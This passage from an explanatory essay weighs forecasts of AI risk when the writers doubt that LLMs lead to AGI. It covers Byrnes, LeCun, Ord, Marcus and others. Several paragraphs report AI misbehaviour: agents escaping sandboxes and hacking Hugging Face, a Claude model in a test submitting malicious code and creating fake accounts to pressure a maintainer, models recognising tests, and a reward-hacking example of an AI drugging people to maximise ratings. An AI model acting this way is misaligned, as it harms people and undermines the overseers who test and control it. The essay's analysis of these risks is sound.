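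Another objection is that evolution proceeds by small steps that are each useful, so the brain's method is probably a collection of improvements, perhaps 20 of them. Researchers might find a few and then struggle for years with the rest. Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist but thinks they will still be less impressive than LLMs. That would explain why nobody noticed them, but the last few improvements could still be hard to find.

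Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group did. Byrnes's forecast allows two years, and Greenblatt's estimate covers a much narrower event, so comparing the two estimates exaggerates their disagreement. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and he thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

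### What Byrnes has added in 2026

Byrnes returned to the speed of takeoff in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026. He argues that better training data, adjustments to particular hardware and double counting explain much of the progress often credited to better algorithms, which are said to cut the computing power needed to train an LLM of a given quality by a factor of three or four every year. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best that a method can do, and he expects the same to happen with the next method. He also says that he is no expert on LLMs and that the evidence is not very strong.

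The same estimate could support Greenblatt, who thinks a new method might start a thousand times less efficient than the brain. At 30% improvement a year, closing that gap would take about 26 years. The history of LLMs is evidence for a sudden takeoff only if the new method is already close to its limit when it first works, and Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether it would be.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March, Byrnes argues that copying people can't teach an LLM to keep learning as people do. If developers got around this, he says, the learning would come from extra code that collected new data and retrained the model. He expects an LLM that retrained itself on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes and get worse, unless something selected the ideas that led to good results. That selection would reintroduce the kind of training he considers dangerous.

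Byrnes has had to account for how much LLMs have improved. Early in the year he admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him, and he stopped saying that they would "plateau", since a chess program can keep getting better at chess without becoming general. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* defends his account of where their abilities come from. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of the computing power for training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model takes in. He also notes that people can still mostly read the reasoning that models write out, although reinforcement learning does nothing by itself to keep it readable.

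Commenters replied that a little information can matter a great deal, because a model's goals and habits of reasoning might take far less information to specify than the facts it knows. Byrnes largely agreed. This concession is important for his view of safety, because it means a small amount of reinforcement learning could undo much of the niceness that LLMs get from human text. He is still confident that LLMs could not wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy alone. He also leans towards thinking they could not wipe out humanity at all, but he is less confident about that.

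### When doubt about LLMs should raise the estimate of risk

Doubt about deep learning raises the total risk by a given date only if another kind of AI is likely enough to arrive by then, and dangerous enough, to outweigh the chance that no AGI arrives. With the figures from the opening example, if half of the probability taken from deep learning goes to another method, that method must carry a risk above 19% for the total risk to rise.

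This could happen even if some of Byrnes's numbers are wrong. If training took a thousand chips instead of one and takeoff took five years, the new AI might still be more dangerous because nobody knew how to give it decent motives. Even if alignment weren't especially difficult, a fast takeoff could make the AI more dangerous by leaving no time to correct ordinary mistakes. But if Greenblatt is right that the method will develop gradually and that most current safety techniques will carry over, the risk may be about the same by either route. In that case, doubt about deep learning would lower the total risk, because some of the probability would go to "no AGI".

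Whether doubt about LLMs should increase concern depends as much on the danger of AGI built from LLMs as on the danger of brain-like AI, and Byrnes's own views make an increase harder to justify. He thinks AGI built from LLMs would need so much reinforcement learning and continual learning that it would lose most of what makes LLMs safe now. He also expects that it would invent brain-like AI. Suppose brain-like AI carries a 90% risk. If AGI from LLMs carries a 10% risk, doubt about LLMs raises the total risk once more than about a tenth of the probability taken from LLMs goes to brain-like AI. If AGI from LLMs carries an 80% risk, that share has to be nearly nine tenths. Doubt about LLMs therefore raises the risk estimate most for someone who thinks LLMs are fairly safe but accepts Byrnes's view of what would replace them.

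## LeCun and Ord on whether more time brings more safety

Yann LeCun doubts LLMs as much as Byrnes does and is trying to build their successor. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. LeCun thinks people will have years to make human-level AI safe, and that they can do little of this work until someone has a design for such AI. Toby Ord also thinks human-level AI could be decades away, but he wants people to start working on safety now.

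### LeCun's case for waiting

LeCun has long said that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive. In a Facebook post reproduced in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022), he wrote that scaling was necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient, because some fundamental concepts were still missing. He added that a few might be "around the corner", but nobody knew how many there were. But in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain.

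In October 2023, LeCun told the Financial Times, in an interview that Today in the Markets reposted, that regulating the most advanced AI models was like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before jets existed. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* also reports his complaint that regulating AI research would be counterproductive and would mainly help the companies asking for it.

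He set out the comparison more fully in May 2024, after a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that we first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. In the rest of the post, reprinted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he wrote that engineers could hardly have made long-haul jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. Jets became safe through decades of building, finding faults and fixing them. He expects AI to take years to become as smart as a cat and more years to match a person, with engineers making it safer at each stage.

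*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity.

LeCun repeated much of this in Seoul on 12 October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. LeCun said AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule people. He also said developing AI is safer than building jets, provided there are proper safety standards.

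The history of flight supports only part of his argument. Engineers in 1925 could not have found the fault that made two Comets, the first jet airliners, break up in the air in 1954. Investigators traced it to metal fatigue by studying wreckage and by repeatedly pressurising a Comet's cabin in a water tank until it burst. But governments began regulating flying before there were jets. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 provided for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, and all three practices were useful when jets arrived.

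The comparison also assumes that people survive the first serious failures and can learn from them. The Comet crashes killed the people on board, but engineers could then fix the design. LeCun expects AI's failures to be similarly correctable because he expects gradual progress. Byrnes, who expects a sharp takeoff, thinks the first serious failure could leave people no chance to learn from it.

### What LeCun is building

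LeCun is now working on the design that he says is missing. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs. The Paris company is building these models for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun hopes Korea will contribute its manufacturing strength and AI talent.

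Given the present state of the world and a possible action, a world model predicts the state that would follow. A system with a good world model can plan by searching for a series of actions whose predicted result matches the goal someone gives it. LeCun says a pure LLM doesn't search this way, because it only produces one piece of text after another.

Training a world model on video is difficult because nobody can predict every detail of the next frame. With text, a model can give a probability to each possible next word, but there are far too many possible frames to do the same. LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network reduces the video to an abstract summary that leaves out the unpredictable details, and another predicts how the summary will change. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the first network gives the same summary for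 everything, so the second network's predictions are perfect but useless.

According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun also says that such systems would be controllable and safe by design, whereas LLMs rely on fine-tuning.

### Byrnes's reply about lead time

LeCun published an outline of his plan in 2022, so people who worry about safety can already study it. Byrnes did so in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), focusing on the "intrinsic cost", LeCun's version of a reward function, which scores how bad each situation is. The AI tries to keep this score low over the long run. LeCun briefly suggested that being with people and seeing them happy should feel good to the AI.

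Byrnes worked out how somemight build that. People would watch video from a robot's cameras and rate, from 1 to 10, how joyful the humans in it seemed, whether they were praising the robot, and so on. Developers would train a network to predict these ratings, then build it permanently into the AI. But the AI could get the highest predicted ratings by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they thanked it. This would exploit the network's mistakes about situations unlike any it was trained on.

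Byrnes found this problem without a working system to study, and he says researchers already have all the information they need to start making progress on it. He also rejects the defence that an early plan naturally leaves details for later. He argues that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species should stop all other work until they know how to make it care about people or keep it under human control, especially as nobody is sure this can be done.

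Byrnes's example shows that some useful work can begin before a design is finished, but not that researchers could complete the work in advance or that the final system would resemble LeCun's outline. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the design that might fix the problems he found. This is the kind of refinement LeCun recommends, though on paper, where mistakes do little harm.

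### How long after the design?

LeCun could still be right to wait if the path from a credible design to a dangerous system is long enough. Suppose making the new AI safe takes 20 years of work. If the dangerous system comes 25 years after the design, waiting does no harm. If it comes after ten years, people who waited will be ten years short, but people who had already done half the work will finish just in time. If it comes after two years, the longest Byrnes expects, even those who did half the work in advance will be eight years short.

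LeCun gives reasons to expect a long gap. In *Learning Abstractions* he says that a published idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and that deep learning took that long. He also dismisses the idea that a few people working in secret could build human-level AI.

But LeCun remembers the last part of deep learning's rise as very fast. He says that within 18 months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition, practically every speech recogniser on a phone used a neural network. Image recognition changed within months. Most of the long wait came before the method clearly worked. If the next method follows the same pattern, much of LeCun's five to thirty years will be over before most people see any reason to make it safe.

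LeCun's argument also makes the wait less reassuring. If nobody can do useful safety work before there is a design, people will be no better prepared for a design that arrives in 2045 than for one that arrives in 2030. Anyone comforted by the extra 15 years must think people can do something useful with them.

### Which safety work would carry over

How much they can do depends on how much of today's safety work would apply to an AI that is not an LLM.

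| Present work | Value if the next AI is not an LLM |
|---|---|
| Specifying goals | High: any AI that pursues a goal may do so in ways its makers did not want |
| Security | High: limits on access and protection against theft matter for any powerful system |
| Incident reporting | High, if the rules cover serious failures of any AI |
| Institutions | Fairly high, though they may need new tests and legal thresholds |
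| Trained people | Fairly high, though some of their knowledge will go out of date |
| Interpreting transformers | Uncertain: it depends on how similar the new networks are |
| Reading written reasoning | Low, if the system plans without words |

LeCun's own comments support the case for working on security now. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the incident was "totally preventable", that the agents had done what people asked, and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the laboratories have a lot of safety work they can do without knowing what will replace the LLM. His diagnosis also shows that refinement is not automatic, since companies can fail to use precautions that other industries already understand.

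Reading an AI's written reasoning for signs of deception or a dangerous plan is much more closely tied to LLMs. LeCun thinks an AI should search for solutions in abstract representations rather than in language. A system like that might produce no written reasoning to check. Developers might be able to inspect its goal and the outcomes it predicts, but would need different tools.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is harder to classify. A detailed map of how one LLM stores facts would help little with another kind of AI. General methods for finding out what a network represents might still work on JEPA, because it also uses neural networks. They would be much less useful if the replacement for LLMs didn't use neural networks.

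People can use the skills they gain from studying one design on another, even when their results don't apply to it. The reply to Byrnes gives this as a reason to study LeCun's architecture, even for readers who don't expect it to work, because doing so is good practice at finding faults in alignment proposals, including those written by AI.

The best mix of work depends on how strongly a person doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, and on when they expect AGI to arrive. Suppose a technique made for LLMs would be twice as useful as a general one if AGI came from LLMs, and useless otherwise. It is the better choice for someone who gives LLMs a 70% chance of leading to AGI, but not for someone who gives them 30%. AGI that arrives in the next two or three years will probably be built from LLMs, so even a doubter may want some LLM-specific work as insurance.

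### Ord's broad timelines

Ord starts from a view that LeCun's 2022 post shares, that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He chose this threshold because most work meant to influence the outcome has to take effect before AI reaches it. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100, with a 10% chance of arrival before about 2029 and a 10% chance after about 2126.

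Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, and assuming that one's own side is right would be overconfident. Many of the forecasters also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, well known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% range extended past 2050.

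Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecasts much earlier, but even its November update left a substantial chance that such AI would not arrive before 2028. The evidence from 2026 is a good reason to move Ord's whole range earlier, but it doesn't justify planning for a single year.

Ord warns officials against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they are unlikely to agree until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

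### Preparing for early and late arrival

Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of AI by putting more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, and some may be betting on early arrival rather than preparing in case it happens.

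If transformative AI comes late, the world will have changed. Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028, the US president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies would probably be much the same as they were when he wrote. By 2035, two presidential elections will have passed, and a financial crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies. China may have overtaken the West in chips, partly because US export controls gave it a reason to build its own industry. Unemployment might be above 10%, and voters might demand rules on AI that no legislature would pass today.

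So a plan built around today's companies and officials could be worthless by 2035, while an idea that seems politically impossible now might succeed. Ord also thinks people who worry about AI should be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI came late. He expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many people read the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

If AGI arrives late, slow projects also have time to produce results. Ord's examples include founding an organisation, doing basic research, training students and rising to a senior post in government. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of specialists, and governments seek their advice. Someone in 2016 who was sure that AGI was five years away might not have bothered to start it.

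Ord uses the example of a book to show how to account for the risk that work comes too late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, a project that takes effect in 2038, his median date for transformative AI, keeps about half. To be worth choosing, it must be at least twice as valuable, before this adjustment, as the best quick alternative. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after the adjustment.

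Someone with shorter timelines, who sees a 65% chance of transformative AI arriving before 2028, should expect a book started now to keep at most 35% of its value.

Each person working on AI safety and governance can also make more difference now, because few people do this work compared with the number Ord expects later. He thinks this sometimes outweighs the risk that the work will come too late. Starting early also gives fields and organisations more time to grow by training people who train others, and money can only partly make up for a late start.

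Researchers who work on safety later will know more about the system they have to make safe, and they will have better tools, probably including AI. This makes LeCun's advice most convincing for detailed engineering and least convincing for building a field or an institution. Before anyone has designed an AI, for example, a regulator cannot write its final safety test but can hire and train the people who will.

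### When early effort does harm

Some early work will turn out to be useless. If AMI Labs or another company replaces the LLM, researchers may have spent whole careers on methods that no longer apply. That would be a loss, because good safety researchers are few and could have worked on something else.

Misdirected work could also increase the danger. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it then helped turn LLMs into popular products, which brought in more money for building stronger ones. Detailed rules for LLMs might push developers towards a method that the rules don't cover. Another problem, raised by LeCun's complaint about regulation, is that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors, whether or not the rules made AI safer.

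These objections are strongest against expensive rules that assume a particular design, and weak against work that is cheap, easy to change and useful for many kinds of AI. For example, if LLMs disappeared next year, a law requiring companies to report serious accidents would still make sense, but one requiring them to keep their models' written reasoning readable might no longer apply to anything.

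### When delay lowers the risk

Even with well-chosen protective work, delay lowers the risk only if that work outpaces the combined effect of changes that make AI more dangerous. Computing power gets cheaper, more groups learn how to use it, and competition gives them a reason to skip precautions.

A simple model shows how this could go either way. Suppose *n* groups can build the new AI, each has a probability *q* of losing control of it, and a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the risk is

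1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Case | Groups (*n*) | Chance that each fails (*q*) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives now | 3 | 5% | 14% |
| Ten years later, no new groups | 3 | 2% | 6% |
| Ten years later, four times as many groups | 12 | 2% | 22% |
| Ten years later, four times as many groups and better safety work | 12 | 1% | 11% |

In the third case, safety work has cut each group's chance of failure by more than half, but the delay has still made the world more dangerous. When the risks are small, the total risk is roughly *n* × *q*, so delay helps only if *q* shrinks by a larger factor than *n* grows. With 12 groups, *q* would have to fall below about 1.3%.

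The model leaves out the possibility that one careful group might use its AI to protect everyone from the others, which would make the number of groups less important. LeCun would also reject the model's assumption that a single failure could be catastrophic.

Whether a delay makes AI safer also depends on its cause. People who doubt deep learning usually expect a delay because nobody has found the right method. The compute overhang would keep growing during such a delay, so many more people could afford to use the method when it arrived. If limits on chips caused the delay, they would also slow the growth in cheap computing, though Ord's example of China shows that such limits can create new competitors.

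LeCun argues in *Learning Abstractions* that secrecy slows research and that a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community. Publishing a new design would let many more people look for faults in it, which should lower *q*, but it would also let many more groups build it. The danger from these extra groups would depend partly on how much the safety methods cost. If a precaution doubled the price of training, a company in a close race might leave it out, even if researchers had spent years perfecting it.

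## Gary Marcus on danger from AI that is not general

If AGI is decades away, people will live with AI that is not general until then. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, doesn't believe that LLMs will become AGI, but he thinks AI that is not general is already dangerous. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, an interview from that June. By September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he wanted the public to stop using AI that produces text and images.

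### Access, users and control

Some readers took Marcus's alarm in 2023 as a sign that he had changed his mind about LLMs. Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he still considered them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He was worried about "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has many users and access to the outside world. He argued that people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history because what matters is power, which often means access. His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could in principle destroy the world.

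As an example of access, he cited Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software. On users, he cited a report in which Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that LLMs could make online fraud faster and more convincing and help terrorists gather information. But he called control "the real issue". Developers had little control over their models, and an LLM had already tricked a person into solving a captcha, a test meant to keep automated programs out.

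None of this requires a system to be general, so Marcus is right that doubt about AGI doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. But a mediocre system is also less useful to an attacker. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. One attempt has about a 36% chance of success, while ten independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success. A hacker can often try again within minutes, but someone growing a virus may lose weeks with each mistake and may infect himself. Unreliability therefore protects people much better against biological attacks than against hacking.

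The example of the nuclear codes also suggests a remedy. Someone has to give an AI access to weapons, bank accounts or power stations, and people can refuse without first solving alignment. Denying access is harder with hacking, where the attacker takes access nobody meant to give.

### Danger without extinction

In the June 2023 interview, Marcus said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. Shortly before the interview, a published statement had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he had not signed it. But he could imagine someone using AI to manipulate financial markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into a nuclear war.

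Marcus held much the same view in 2026. In his call for a boycott, he wrote that AI companies were doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, but that he was not very worried about extinction because humans are so widely scattered, varied and resilient. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published the next day, adds that people who predict extinction have never explained convincingly how a superintelligent AI with a motive to kill everyone would do it. He presumes that superintelligence will exist one day.

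Human resilience is a good argument against the claim that AI that isn't general would cause extinction. A war or an epidemic that killed most people would still leave survivors in remote places, and killing them too would take years of deliberate effort. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which could plan to kill the survivors too. The argument also doesn't cover a permanent loss of humanity's power to make meaningful choices, which Cappelen and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survive.

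Marcus does worry about the power of the leading AI companies. He argues that warnings of doom have made them richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each warning. This claim is hard to test, since investors also respond to growing sales.

In December 2025 Marcus described LLMs as "like a dress rehearsal", meaning that they let people think about what a world with AGI would be like, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He also said that nobody can really align LLMs, because they make things up even when people tell them not to, and may also do harm despite being told not to.

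Several incidents in 2026 fit that description. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents at OpenAI were getting out onto the internet in the spring, before the July attack on Hugging Face. In September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

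In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if they told it that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, which counts against Marcus's claim that alignment is impossible for LLMs. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

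### Which catastrophes need AGI?

The earlier calculation gave a 1% risk of existential catastrophe by 2040 if nobody builds AGI. Whether that is reasonable depends on what AI short of AGI could do, and on what else would have to happen for the damage to be permanent.

| Danger | What AI short of AGI could do | What would make it existential |
|---|---|---|
| Military error | Give false warnings or blame the wrong country | A nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers |
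| Biological attack | Help people who lack expertise | Pathogens that reach and kill almost everyone |
| Cyberattack | Exploit flaws faster than people can fix them | Damage so wide that societies cannot rebuild |
| Concentration of power | Watch a population and spread propaganda | Rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation |

Of the dangers from AI, military error requires the least capable system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. That system was far simpler than an LLM. A better warning system might give fewer false alarms, but officers might also trust it more and be slower to overrule it.

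A biological attack needs more help from AI, and companies already treat the threat as real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, that the company had seen "concerning results" when it tested how far its models help with biological work, and had blocked what may have been attempts to use them for bioweapons. But the safeguards are imperfect. According to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that the filters that screen for such misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier.

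Anthropic assesses new kinds of biological and chemical weapon separately from known ones. Known pathogens could kill a great many people, but killing nearly everyone would probably take something new, and designing it takes more skill than following an established method. Even that may not require AGI, since a few expert biologists with a specialised AI might be able to do it.

Hackers could shut down hospitals, payments and electricity across a country, and people would die. But engineers can usually repair or replace computers, so hacking alone seems unlikely to end humanity's prospects. Hacking is more dangerous if it triggers something else, such as the war in Marcus's example.

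Concentration of power is harder to classify. Governments can already use AI for surveillance, which is one of the harms Marcus lists in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026). But dictators still depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, who might refuse to obey. A ruler could escape that dependence only by automating most of the work these people do, which would take something close to AGI. AI short of AGI could therefore make a dictatorship much worse without making it permanent.

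The argument that a danger requires AGI is strongest for AI that seizes power for itself. Such an AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without human help, or control the people who run them.

### Hacking in 2026

Cyberattack is the danger with the most evidence so far. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access because of the model's hacking ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that only a few major technology companies got access, through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them secure their software. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

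In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus suspected the danger was "probably not as bad as they say". He called the question of whether Mythos was AGI a "red herring", writing that the model could do great damage even if it was unreliable outside fields such as coding and mathematics. He wanted governments to oversee releases of such models, because a less careful company might not have held Mythos back.

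Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gave a mixed answer. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

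The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so companies may have found more flaws because they were searching harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that earlier AI tools had already examined. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work are that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws are serious, both of which save human time.

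Tests of complete attacks also gave mixed results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn notes that AISI could not tell whether Mythos could do much against well-defended systems.

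Attackers may still need expertise to use models like Mythos, but less than they needed with earlier models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who had to direct the models and check their work. But a person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models.

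By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* from the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. That number is a poor measure of damage, because one flaw in a hospital's systems can matter more than a hundred in obscure programs.

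In October a wave of hacks became known as "Black October". Marcus quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic warning that things would get much worse before they got better, and that security teams had to hold on for about 18 months. Clinton urged them to ask their companies for help with "the basics" rather than with AI. That suggests many organisations were still neglecting ordinary precautions, which would leave them vulnerable with or without AI. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus expects AI to cost lives and thinks letting the industry police itself leaves infrastructure exposed.

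These events support Marcus's claim that AI can become more dangerous without becoming AGI. But they don't show that danger is as separate from generality as he suggests, because Mythos is a general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking program. Its skill at hacking may have come largely from better programming and planning, which would also help with many other jobs. None of the attacks came close to an existential catastrophe.

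### Low risk because of limited ability

The best evidence for the doubters comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent lesser kinds of misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. It concedes that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in its first report to "low" in this one.

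Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the review appeared without redactions.

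For the models of July 2026, METR accepts a version of the doubters' inference, that AI that can't do enough is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But an AI that is not general is not necessarily "limited", because it could become good at evading its monitors or sabotaging research long before it could do everything a nurse or a chief executive does. Someone who thinks LLMs will never be general still has to explain why they will not acquire those skills. The review also concerned misalignment, so it gives little reassurance about the use of AI by terrorists or careless military commanders.

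The reassurance may not last long either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they more than doubled between mid-July and early December. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead. Training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

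### The risk of a long wait

The 1% risk in the sum covers the 14 years to 2040, or about 0.07% a year. At that rate, someone who expected AGI to take 30 years would face a risk of about 2% before it arrived. If the risk over 14 years were 5%, the risk over 30 years would be about 10%, as high as the risk from AGI itself in the opening example. The danger also exists if AGI does arrive, because AGI in 2035 would follow nine years of weaker AI.

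But the yearly risk might not stay the same. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year as defences improved, the total risk would never exceed 2%, no matter how many years passed. Clinton's 18 months imply something like this for hacking, since companies can repair software in days once they know about a flaw. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer, so the risk of a biological attack would probably fall more slowly.

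## Narayanan and Kapoor on whether slow adoption makes AI manageable

Defences have more time to improve if AI changes the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people can control it with the kinds of rules, institutions and engineering already used for other powerful technologies. They also think drastic policies meant to contain a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

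### From a new method to a changed workplace

The essay distinguishes new methods, such as LLMs, from the applications people build with them. People and firms then have to adopt these applications, and organisations, habits and laws have to change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't have to cause a sudden change in the economy.

Electric power, for example, hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

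Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is spreading no faster than earlier technologies. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people produced about a quarter more per hour when they used AI.

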